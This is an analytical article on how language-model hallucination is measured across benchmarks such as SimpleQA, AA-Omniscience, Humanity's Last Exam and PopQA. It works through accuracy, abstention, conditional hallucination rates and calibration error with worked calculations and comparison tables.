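| PersonQA | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Hallucination rate | 16% | 33% | 48% |
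| Implied abstentions | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| Implied error rate among attempted answers | 25% | 36% | 57% |

On this reading, o3 attempted 29 more questions per hundred than o1, which produced 12 more correct answers and 17 more wrong ones. Each answer o3 gave was about 1.4 times as likely to be wrong as one from o1, and the rest of the doubling came from answering more often. This fits OpenAI's explanation that o3 makes more claims overall, and so more accurate and more inaccurate ones. OpenAI added that it needed more research to understand the cause. To explain o4-mini's result, it pointed to the model's size, since smaller models have less world knowledge.

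The same card reported much higher hallucination rates on SimpleQA: 44% for o1, 51% for o3 and 79% for o4-mini. These attracted less attention, perhaps because the gap between o1 and o3 was smaller than on PersonQA. Outsiders can inspect SimpleQA's questions, but the programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted at the time that OpenAI appeared to have shared no further details of PersonQA. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how obscure PersonQA's facts are or how many of its labels are wrong. Four months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported SimpleQA results in its section on hallucinations and left PersonQA out.

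That card also reports higher SimpleQA accuracy than the April card did for the same models, 54% instead of 49% for o3 and 24% instead of 20% for o4-mini. OpenAI warns that it takes comparison figures from the latest version of each model, which may differ from the launch version. A five-point difference between two models can therefore be no larger than the difference between two published scores for the same model.

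### Recall scores and search scores

Models now do far better on these questions from memory. On SimpleQA Verified, GPT-4o answered 34% correctly in the September 2025 paper. That December, Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model 70.2%. Both companies have since released newer models, including Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1, so the best score today is probably higher.

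Accuracy on this test also depends on how often a model guesses. The research group Epoch AI, which runs the test independently, found that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page says that on August 27, 2026, the group began telling models that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers. Abstentions fell from an average of 15% to under 1%, and Epoch retired its earlier scores.

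This makes its accuracy figures a cleaner comparison of what models can recall, but useless as a measure of hallucination in the ordinary sense, because the tester has asked for guesses.

Web search changes the test more than any revision of the questions has. Haas and colleagues report that models score almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified when they can use search and other tools, and they recommend the test only for measuring recall. He and colleagues found the same effect on the Chinese test. Supplying search results raised GPT-4o's F-score from 60% to 82% and that of Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, from 17% to 73%, which narrowed the gap between them from 42 points to 9.

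With search, a model has to find the right page and copy the fact correctly, and how much it has memorized matters little. A score with search is therefore the better guide to a chatbot that searches the web before it answers, while a score without search is the better guide to a model that has to rely on memory.

### Where short questions fall short

The top recall scores can still rise, but by less than the remaining 28%, part of which must consist of faulty questions that survived the cleanup. With 1,000 questions, sampling error alone is nearly three points either way, so the test can't establish whether Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Mythos Preview has better recall. Leaked answers could also inflate scores. Epoch AI suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct was trained on the test's contents.

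The questions also reflect what paid trainers chose to write, which may differ from what people want to know. Google's later test FACTS Parametric, part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), starts instead from questions that reflect many users' interests. Wikipedia must support every answer, so models have probably seen the facts in training. But this test too keeps only questions that challenge current models, which makes its error rates higher than users would see on typical questions.

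A SimpleQA answer contains one fact, whereas a chatbot's reply may contain dozens. Wei and colleagues leave open whether a model that does well on short answers will also do well on long replies. In a long reply, a model can leave out facts it is unsure of, but on a SimpleQA question it must either answer or abstain.

These tests also provide little evidence about professional knowledge. After Wikipedia, the most common source in SimpleQA is fandom.com, a site where fans write about television series, films and games. A high score is good evidence that a model remembers award winners, album dates and episode numbers, but much weaker evidence that it knows the case law, drug interactions or engineering standards a specialist would ask about.

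## Expert-level questions: AA-Omniscience and Humanity's Last Exam

Artificial Analysis released AA-Omniscience in November 2025 to test knowledge people use at work, which trivia-style tests mostly leave out. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose these domains partly because together they account for 44% of US wages.

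Models answer from memory, without search or other tools. Recall still matters for a model that can search, because the model has to know what to search for. In an example from Jackson and colleagues, a user asks about MCP, meaning the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. A model that has never learned the term might search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead.

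### Questions from an automated agent

Paid trainers wrote the questions in SimpleQA. For AA-Omniscience, an automated agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 drafted the questions from official documentation and other authoritative publications, then revised and filtered them. People only reviewed and validated the results. Two of the questions, each with a single short answer, ask how many arteries cross the pelvic brim to enter the lesser pelvis in adult men and which Python command-line option does the same job as a certain environment variable.

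Many drafts were ambiguous or made sense only to someone looking at the source text. The agent rewrote some of these and discarded others:

| Draft question | Problem | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law? | Several cases fit | Now specifies a Privy Council case from 2020 |
| What error does the "super.prop" example produce? | Refers to an example in the source | Now names JavaScript and the operation that causes the error |
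| How much would the Bingham Canyon mine produce with copper at 70 cents a pound? | Ambiguous | Discarded |
| On what date did the Python 3.13 documentation last change? | Concerns the source, not the subject | Discarded |

To keep the set hard, Jackson and colleagues tested each question on models from many companies. The difficulty is therefore relative to those models, as with SimpleQA, and does not directly measure how hard an expert would find the questions.

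AA-Omniscience acknowledges that relying on GPT-5 for every step could favour OpenAI's models if the wording suits them. But GPT-5 had no great advantage in knowledge, since it answered only 39% of the questions correctly without the sources it had used to write them. Another limitation is that all the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries.

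### Instructions and grading

Artificial Analysis tells each model the topic and asks for only the answer. It also tells the model to say so if it doesn't know or needs more context or tools, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". Every wrong answer on AA-Omniscience therefore comes from a model that was told it could decline. The instructions don't give the size of the penalty for a wrong answer, so a model can't work out exactly how sure it needs to be before answering.

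Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers in the original test. Jackson and colleagues picked it because it agreed with human graders more closely than GPT-5 and two other models did. Some examples in its instructions conflict. A reply of 100.2 million counts as correct when the reference answer is 100 million, but a reply of 28.1 million is only partially correct when the reference answer is 28 million, because it gives more detail than the question required.

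The difference matters a little because a partial answer lowers a model's accuracy without counting as a hallucination. When Jackson and colleagues ran the test ten times on a sample of models, the net scores barely changed. This shows that the procedure is repeatable, but the grader could still be making the same mistakes in every run.

### The launch results

Only three of the 36 models scored above zero: Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. The table compares two of them with GPT-5 and the much smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku. The overall error rates and the net scores marked "about" are calculated from the other figures.

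| Model | Accuracy | Conditional hallucination rate | Overall error rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | just above 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | about −10 |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the same accuracy on the same questions, each missing 61 out of 100. GPT-5 gave wrong answers to 49 of those and Grok 4 to 39, so they differed only in how they responded when they lacked the answer. Claude 4.1 Opus got slightly fewer questions right than either, but ranked first because it gave far fewer wrong answers.

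Claude 4.1 Opus ranked first, but its answers were only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Leaving partial answers aside, it attempted about 67 of every 100 questions and got 31 of them wrong.

The ranking also depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could subtract half a point for each one, so that guessing would raise the expected score if the guess had better than a one-in-three chance of being right. On the launch figures, GPT-5 would then score about 14 and Claude 4.5 Haiku about 5, which reverses their order. Claude 4.1 Opus would stay ahead of Grok 4, but by only about one point. The right penalty depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which varies by use.

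### Model size and subject

Among models whose size is public, larger ones had higher accuracy, as the theory of limited storage predicts. But larger models did not consistently have lower conditional rates. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had a conditional rate of 51% and a better net score than larger versions of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, a very small model, also beat others of its size and some larger ones. Size seems to affect how many questions a model answers correctly more than how often it declines to answer the rest.

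General ability did not reliably predict AA-Omniscience scores either. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the Intelligence Index, the company's combined score for many kinds of task, but poorly on AA-Omniscience because they guessed so often.

No model led in every subject. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. The smaller Grok 4 Fast came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. For doctors or lawyers, the score in their own field is therefore more useful than the overall score. Outsiders can't easily reproduce the subject scores, because Artificial Analysis published only 600 of the 6,000 questions, too few for reliable results by subject.

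### Newer models on the original test

Artificial Analysis used the original test until October 2026, so results from that period show how models changed while the test stayed the same. The figures for GPT-5.5 and the conditional rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview come from bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 на вершине рейтинга ИИ* (2026), a Russian-language news report. The other 2026 figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

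| Model | Accuracy | Conditional hallucination rate | Implied overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 2026 | 55% | 50% | 23% |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | 57% | 86% | 37% |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | 63% | 51% | 19% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, 2026 | 50% | 15% | 8% |

GPT-5.5 had a higher conditional rate than GPT-5 (86% versus 81%) but gave about a quarter fewer wrong answers. It answered many more questions correctly and guessed on nearly all the rest. The conditional rate alone would make the newer model look less reliable.

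Google's models changed in the opposite direction. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro's conditional rate was 38 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, which implies a rate of about 88% for the older model. The rate then fell to 15% with Gemini 4 Argon, although its accuracy was 5 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Argon made fewer mistakes because it declined more questions, not because it knew more. The Decoder also tried Gemini 3.1 Pro on its own fact-checking task, and the model verified only about a quarter of the statements, fewer than Gemini 3 Pro had. The test was informal, but it suggests that greater restraint on AA-Omniscience does not necessarily make a model better at other factual work.

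GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon have almost the same net score, 43 and 42. Out of a hundred questions, Astra gets about 13 more right than Argon and about 11 more wrong. A reader who checks every answer would probably prefer Astra, but one who can't would have good reason to prefer Argon.

Some reports give 100% minus the conditional rate. In March 2026, The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reported a record "non-hallucination rate" of 78% for Grok 4.20, which corresponds to a conditional rate of 22%.

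### Version 1.1

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The company says it removed saturated questions and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and corrected questions that were ambiguous or had errors. It also switched the grader to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Most models scored lower on the new version, which Artificial Analysis attributes to the changed dataset, not to any decline in the models.

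Several things changed at once, so the drop doesn't measure only how much harder the questions became. One of the changes, removing questions that models got right, lowers the net score even if the remaining answers stay the same. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 20. Its net score is 40 and its conditional rate is 50%. If the tester deletes 30 of the questions it got right, the net score falls to about 14. The conditional rate stays at 50%, because it is calculated only from the questions the model didn't get right.

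That makes Gemini 4 Argon's result hard to explain. Its conditional rate fell from 15% on the original test to 4% on version 1.1, and deleting questions it had answered correctly cannot have caused the fall. Argon may have been more likely to decline the new questions, or the new grader may have been more lenient. Corrections to the answer key could also have lowered the rate. Argon answered only about 8% of the original questions wrongly. If 3% of the reference answers were faulty, as OpenAI estimated for SimpleQA, some of those apparent hallucinations would have been correct answers marked wrong.

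On its results page, Artificial Analysis lists these leaders:

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Lowest conditional hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Argon almost never gives a wrong answer and is not in the top three by net score, so its accuracy cannot be above about 48%.

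News reports have confused these figures. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives Carbon a rate of 4.2%, but Artificial Analysis' results page lists 11%. Since the page lists 4% for Argon, Voss may have attributed one Gemini model's result to the other. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) describes Carbon as the least likely to hallucinate, based on its net score. Carbon leads on net score, but Argon has the lower hallucination rate.

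Artificial Analysis published a new set of sample questions with version 1.1. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions were almost perfectly correlated (*r* = 0.991) and differed by an average of 0.2 points. The public questions are therefore a fair sample of the whole test. But the comparison was made at launch, before developers had much chance to train on the public questions, so it can't rule out inflated scores on them later.

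The company also feeds the results into its Intelligence Index, where accuracy has a weight of 10% and one minus the conditional rate has a weight of 5%. With these weights, a model can lose points by answering one more question correctly. Out of 100 questions, Fable gets about 68 right and 22 wrong, and abstains or gives a partial answer on the other 10. If it answered one of those 10 correctly, its conditional rate would rise from 22/32 to 22/31, and its contribution to the index would fall slightly, from 8.36 points to 8.35. The net score doesn't have this flaw, because a correct answer always raises it.

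### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known expert-level test, a set of very hard academic questions from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. The test does not report a hallucination rate. *Nature* published an account of it in 2026 as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The final version has 2,500 questions in mathematics, the natural sciences and the humanities. About a quarter are multiple choice, and 14% require the model to interpret an image.

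Nearly 1,000 specialists from 50 countries contributed questions to *Humanity's Last Exam*, competing for $500,000 in prizes. According to Scale Labs' results page for the test, a question went to reviewers with graduate degrees only if several leading models failed to answer it correctly. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this first step. The organisers later removed questions that a model could answer easily with a web search.

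When Humanity's Last Exam launched in January 2025, the leading models all scored below 10%. The Decoder reported that DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, with 9.4% on the text-only questions. By November 2026 the top score was 54.8%. Human experts score around 90% in their own fields, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026).

The remaining 45% includes every question the model failed to answer correctly, whether it invented a fact, made an algebra mistake or admitted that it didn't know, so it is not a hallucination rate. The test gives no credit for admitting ignorance, so a model loses nothing by guessing. The organisers ask each model to state how confident it is in its answer instead of counting abstentions.

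### From stated confidence to calibration error

Each answer comes with a confidence between 0% and 100%. To calculate the calibration error, the tester sorts the answers by confidence and divides them into groups. For each group *b*, the tester compares the average stated confidence with the share of answers that were correct. The gaps are then combined as a root mean square:

calibration error = √[ Σ (*n_b* / *N*) × (confidence_*b* − accuracy_*b*)² ]

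where *n_b* is the number of answers in the group and *N* is the total. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 50 right, then gives 100 more with 60% confidence and gets 40 right. The gaps are 40 and 20 points, and the calibration error is about 32. It is slightly higher than the average gap of 30 because squaring gives more weight to large gaps. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0, even if it got most of the questions wrong.

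This is closer to the ordinary meaning of hallucination than accuracy is. A model that gives a wrong answer with 95% confidence has presented it as true, which is hardly the case at 10%. AA-Omniscience can't distinguish the two cases because models give only an answer, without a confidence level.

When Humanity's Last Exam launched, calibration errors were above 80%, which Scale Labs describes as strong evidence of hallucination in every model measured. Question selection probably exaggerated the problem for the models used to filter the questions. Suppose a well-calibrated model is 70% confident in each of its answers to 100 questions and gets 30 wrong. On a test of only those 30 questions, it would look overconfident, with 70% confidence and 0% accuracy. Models released later weren't directly used to choose the questions, so their calibration errors are better evidence.

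Those errors are lower but still large. In August 2025, the most accurate model on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* results page had an accuracy of 25.3% and a calibration error of 50. The leader in November 2026 had an accuracy of 54.8% and an error of 39. Higher accuracy alone can account for part of such an improvement. If a model claimed 95% confidence in every answer, raising its accuracy from 5% to 55% would reduce its calibration error from 90 to 40, even if it had become no better at judging its own answers.

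Comparing models with the same accuracy avoids this problem. The second- and third-placed models in November 2026 both got about 46% of the questions right, but their calibration errors were 20 and 51. Average confidence can't exceed accuracy by more than the calibration error, so the second-placed model was at most about 67% confident on average. Its stated confidence is somewhat useful for deciding which answers to check, and the third-placed model's is much less so.

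### Failing to recall and failing to reason

Humanity's Last Exam includes both recall and reasoning questions. Live Science quotes one that asks for Jason's maternal great-grandfather in Greek mythology, which a model can answer only if it has retained the family tree. A physics question describes a block that slides without friction on a rail while attached to a rigid, massless rod, and asks how the forces on it are related.

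Mistakes on these two questions need different remedies. A reference book would fix a mistake about Jason's ancestors, but more time to reason would not help a model that never learned them. A reference book would help little with the physics question, because the model has probably learned the principles already. With more time, it may find its mistake by checking the derivation or trying a special case. Most people who worry about chatbots inventing facts are also not thinking of mistakes in long calculations.

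Deciding whether to abstain is also different for recall and reasoning questions. On a recall question, a model may have some sign that it lacks the fact, such as several answers that seem equally plausible. On a reasoning question, every step of a faulty argument can look convincing, so the model may have no reason to doubt its answer. The calibration error for the full exam combines both types of question, so a high value could come from either.

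HLE-Diamond makes it easier to separate knowledge from reasoning, because its questions are split evenly between the two and Artificial Analysis reports a score for each half as well as the total. Researchers in the relevant fields helped clean up the original questions. Accuracy on the knowledge half is the better comparison with AA-Omniscience, but the tests still differ. For example, 272 of the 1,000 HLE-Diamond questions include an image, and a model that cannot process images has to answer them from the text alone.

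According to a Chinese technology news report, IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 68% on HLE-Diamond in Artificial Analysis' tests by the end of October 2026, compared with 37% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Scale Labs, which runs the test separately, listed a top score of 60.6%, with Gemini 4 Argon third at 53.2%. Argon tends to decline questions, but these overall scores give no credit for that.

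Artificial Analysis has since built a version of Humanity's Last Exam that uses only the text-only multiple-choice questions and lets models decline to answer. It has adapted AA-Omniscience in a similar way, so a tester can see whether a model that declines to answer questions about obscure facts also declines to answer problems it cannot solve.

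## The same models on both kinds of test

Four models have published results on both SimpleQA and the original AA-Omniscience: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The testers reported different measures, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But each set of results contains enough information to calculate the missing measures and put both tests on the same scale.

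### Converting the published figures

The SimpleQA results come from *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. In February 2026, its researchers asked each model all 4,326 questions twice, with no instructions about guessing, and averaged the two runs. They published each model's accuracy and its net score, which ranges from −1 to 1.

GPT-5 had an accuracy of 0.49 and a net score of 0.05. The net score is accuracy minus the overall error rate, so:

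- overall error rate = 0.49 − 0.05 = 0.44
- share of questions missed = 1 − 0.49 = 0.51
- conditional hallucination rate = 0.44 / 0.51, or about 86%

The remaining 7% of the questions are abstentions, because SimpleQA has no partial credit.

The published AA-Omniscience figures include accuracy and the conditional rate, but not the overall error rate. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) reports 43% accuracy and a 58% conditional rate for that model. The model did not answer 57% of the questions correctly, so its overall error rate is 0.57 × 0.58, or 33%. Subtracting 33 from 43 gives 10, which matches the published net score.

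The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gives 53% and 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, which imply an overall error rate of 41% and a net score of 12. The published score is 13 because of rounding. The figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 come from Jackson and colleagues. The Decoder's article mistakenly attributes GPT-5's 81% to GPT-5.1, a newer model that had a lower conditional rate than Claude Opus 4.5.

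In the table below, figures in italics are calculations from the published ones.

| Model and test | Accuracy | Overall error rate | Abstained or partly correct | Conditional hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, SimpleQA | 71% | *28%* | *1%* | *97%* | 43 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, AA-Omniscience | 53% | *41%* | *6%* | 88% | 13 |
| GPT-5, SimpleQA | 49% | *44%* | *7%* | *86%* | 5 |
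| GPT-5, AA-Omniscience | 39% | *49%* | *12%* | 81% | *−10* |
| Grok 4, SimpleQA | 49% | *47%* | *4%* | *92%* | 2 |
| Grok 4, AA-Omniscience | 39% | *39%* | *22%* | 64% | just above 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, SimpleQA | 37% | *30%* | *33%* | *48%* | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, AA-Omniscience | 43% | *33%* | *24%* | 58% | 10 |

### Most of the gap disappears

GPT-5's hallucination rates on SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience are similar when both are calculated with the same formula. Its wrong answers make up 44% of all questions on SimpleQA and 49% on AA-Omniscience, or 86% and 81% of the questions it did not answer correctly. Comparing the 44% for SimpleQA with the published 81% for AA-Omniscience mixes the two formulas and makes GPT-5 appear to hallucinate almost twice as often on expert-level questions. Swapping the formulas would make the lookup test look far worse, at 86% against 49%.

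The conditional rate is lower on the expert-level test for three of the four models. Grok 4's rate falls the most, from 92% to 64%. If Grok 4 had guessed as readily on AA-Omniscience as it did on SimpleQA, it would have answered about 56% of the questions wrong instead of 39%. Claude Opus 4.5's rate rises from 48% to 58%.

The overall error rate is higher on AA-Omniscience than on SimpleQA for three models and lower for Grok 4. The average across the four models is 37% on SimpleQA and 41% on AA-Omniscience, a much smaller difference than the one between the published rates.

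The error rate among attempted answers matters more to someone who has just received an answer. Excluding partial answers, it rises from 28% on the lookup test to 44% on the expert-level test for Gemini 3 Pro, and from 47% to 56% for GPT-5. It hardly changes for Grok 4 (49% and 50%) or Claude Opus 4.5 (45% and 43%).

### Formula, accuracy and abstention

GPT-5's conditional rate on AA-Omniscience is 37 points higher than its overall error rate on SimpleQA. Changing the test but keeping the formula adds 5 points, from 44% to 49%. Changing the formula from the overall rate to the conditional rate adds the other 32.

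The 5-point increase from the change of test combines two opposite effects, because the overall error rate is the share of questions missed multiplied by the conditional rate. GPT-5's share of missed questions was 10 points higher on AA-Omniscience, which raised its overall error rate by 8 points (10 points times about 84%, the average of its two conditional rates). Its conditional rate was about 5 points lower, which reduced the overall error rate by 3 points (5 points times 56%, the average share missed).

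The same calculation for all four models gives these results, in percentage points:

| Model | Overall error rate, SimpleQA | Effect of accuracy | Effect of abstention | Effect of formula | Conditional rate, AA-Omniscience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28 | +17 | −3 | +47 | 88 |
| GPT-5 | 44 | +8 | −3 | +32 | 81 |
| Grok 4 | 47 | +8 | −16 | +25 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30 | −3 | +6 | +25 | 58 |

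The first row adds up to 89 because of rounding. For AA-Omniscience, the abstention column also includes partial answers, since the published figures don't separate the two.

As in any such split, the size of each effect depends on which change comes first. If the formula changes first, it adds 69 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 42 for GPT-5, 45 for Grok 4 and 18 for Claude Opus 4.5. The change of test then subtracts 9 points for Gemini, 5 for GPT-5 and 28 for Grok, and adds 10 for Claude. In either order, the formula accounts for more than half of every model's gap, and for more than all of Grok 4's, because the change of test reduces that gap.

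Harder questions affect Gemini 3 Pro the most. Its accuracy falls by 18 points, and because it rarely abstains when it can't answer correctly, almost all the extra missed questions become wrong answers. Grok 4 and GPT-5 each lose 10 points of accuracy. Grok 4 offsets this by abstaining more, while GPT-5 mostly doesn't.

The accuracy column is an imperfect measure of difficulty because accuracy also depends on how often a model guesses. Claude Opus 4.5 had lower accuracy on SimpleQA than on the expert-level test, AA-Omniscience, but it declined to answer a third of the SimpleQA questions. When the researchers told it to make its best guess, its SimpleQA accuracy rose from 37% to 46%. The same instruction might have raised its accuracy on AA-Omniscience too, so its results don't establish which test is harder for it.

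### Differences in how the tests were run

Besides the questions, the most important difference between the two sets of results is probably the instructions. On SimpleQA the models saw only the question, while on AA-Omniscience Artificial Analysis also told them to say so if they didn't know the answer. That instruction alone could lower the conditional rate, however hard the questions were.

Grok 4's results fit this explanation. On SimpleQA, when the researchers told the models that abstaining would earn half a point, Grok's net score rose from 2 to 22, the largest gain among the four models. A model this sensitive to instructions could well have a conditional rate 28 points lower on a test that invites it to abstain.

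The amount of reasoning also differed. Artificial Analysis ran GPT-5 at high reasoning effort and Claude Opus 4.5 in its reasoning mode, whereas the SimpleQA researchers used the default settings of OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Those defaults may have allowed less reasoning, or none. Reasoning can affect general performance considerably. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index with reasoning and 60 without.

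The tests also used different models as graders, GPT-4.1 for SimpleQA and Gemini 2.5 Flash for AA-Omniscience. Only the AA-Omniscience grader could mark an answer partially correct. An answer that was right but too vague might count as wrong on only one of the tests.

Rounding is a smaller problem. It could move the calculated conditional rates on SimpleQA by up to five points for Gemini 3 Pro and about three for the others, which is not enough to reverse the direction of any of the four changes.

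One comparison gives a rough idea of how much the set-up matters when the questions stay the same. OpenAI's own SimpleQA results for its small model gpt-5-thinking-mini give a conditional rate of 33%. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* tested the same model through OpenRouter, under the name GPT-5-mini. The model got 16% of the questions right and 21% wrong and abstained on the rest, which gives a conditional rate of 25%, eight points lower.

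Three of the four changes between SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience are about that size or smaller (5 points for GPT-5, 9 for Gemini 3 Pro and 10 for Claude Opus 4.5), so the set-up could account for any of them. Grok 4's fall is clearly larger, but the instructions may explain it. These results are therefore not good evidence that expert-level questions raise or lower the conditional rate.

### Three more models, including one from 2026

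The later versions of the two tests, SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience v1.1, are harder to compare. Epoch AI now tells models to guess on SimpleQA Verified, so every model's conditional rate there is close to 100%, and only accuracy is worth comparing between the two tests.

For three models, however, the abstentions that Epoch AI recorded before it changed its instructions set an upper limit on the conditional rate. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions, so it answered at most 18% wrongly, and its conditional rate was at most 18%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, so its limit is 36%.

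Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in 2026, declined to answer only 2% of the questions. Its conditional rate would be at least 90% at any accuracy up to 80%, and 93% at the 72% accuracy that Google DeepMind reported for the model's predecessor.

| Model | Declined, SimpleQA Verified | Conditional rate, SimpleQA Verified (calculated) | Conditional rate, original AA-Omniscience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82% | at most 18% | 26% |
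| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | at most 36% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2% | probably above 90% | 50% |

Jackson and colleagues report that the most cautious model in their study declined 58% of the questions and that every other model declined 35% or fewer. Haiku was almost certainly the most cautious model, because it answered only about 38% of the questions, whether correctly or wrongly. It declined fewer expert-level questions than lookup questions, even though only the expert-level instructions invited it to decline.

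Across both comparisons, the conditional rate is higher on the expert-level test for all three Claude models and lower for the four models from other companies. The instructions may explain this split too. Claude models often decline without being asked, so an invitation to abstain changes their behaviour less, while the other models tend to guess unless told they don't have to.

If so, the Claude results are better evidence about the questions themselves, and they suggest that expert-level questions are somewhat harder for models to decline. But three models from one company are likely to behave alike, and Artificial Analysis tested all three with reasoning on, which may have made them more likely to answer.

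For the newest models, scores depend on the test set-up even within AA-Omniscience. Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a net score of 57 for Mythos on the benchmark's public questions, while Artificial Analysis lists Fable at 46 on version 1.1. The harder questions in version 1.1 probably account for much of the difference.

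Fable's safeguards may explain some of the rest, because they can pass a flagged question to another model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the earlier Fable 5, this happened in about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly on scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience. Fable's score may therefore partly reflect a weaker model's answers.

### Whether the rankings agree

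The two tests rank the first four models in similar orders. By conditional rate, Claude Opus 4.5 is best and Gemini 3 Pro worst on both, while GPT-5 and Grok 4 swap second and third place. By net score, Gemini comes first and Claude second on both, while GPT-5 and Grok swap third and fourth. This is weak evidence of agreement, since two random orderings of four models would match at least this closely one time in six.

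The two tests' rankings differ more on accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro leads on both tests, and GPT-5 and Grok 4 tie on both, but Claude Opus 4.5 moves from last on SimpleQA to second on AA-Omniscience. Gemini's overall error rate is the lowest on SimpleQA but the second highest on AA-Omniscience.

Even when two models rank in the same order on both kinds of test, the size of the lead on one is a poor guide to its size on the other. Gemini 3 Pro's net score is 36 points above Claude Opus 4.5's on SimpleQA but only 3 points above on AA-Omniscience. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% of Epoch AI's questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%, yet their conditional rates on AA-Omniscience are almost equal, at 48% and 50%.

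## Experiments that vary how well known the facts are

Comparing SimpleQA with AA-Omniscience cannot isolate the effect of difficulty, because the two tests differ in their instructions and graders as well as their questions. A controlled experiment keeps the instructions and grader fixed. The tester writes one question template, such as "Who directed [film]?", fills it in with films that range from famous to obscure, and gives every version to the same model. If the error rate changes, the most likely cause is how well known the film is.

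### Accuracy falls as facts get rarer

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used this design to build PopQA in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. They took facts at random from Wikidata, a public database, and turned them into about 14,000 questions, using one template for each of 16 kinds of fact, such as a film's director or a person's occupation. They measured a subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page.

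The best of the ten models, a version of GPT-3, answered 35% of the questions correctly overall but only 19% of those about the 4,000 least popular subjects. Size made little difference on these obscure subjects, where two smaller models, with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters, scored 15% and 16%. The correlation between popularity and correct answers was only about 0.4 for GPT-3 and 0.1 for the smallest model in another family. On questions about countries, accuracy was high and did not depend on popularity, probably because names often reveal the country.

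Page views measure what people read, which may differ from what a model was trained on. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both a question's subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a large model with public training data, rose from 25% on questions with about 10 such documents to more than 55% on questions with 10,000.

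Questions about rare facts might also be harder for some other reason. To check, Kandpal and colleagues looked at how well people answered the same questions with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. People did best on the questions with the fewest documents, the opposite of the models' pattern.

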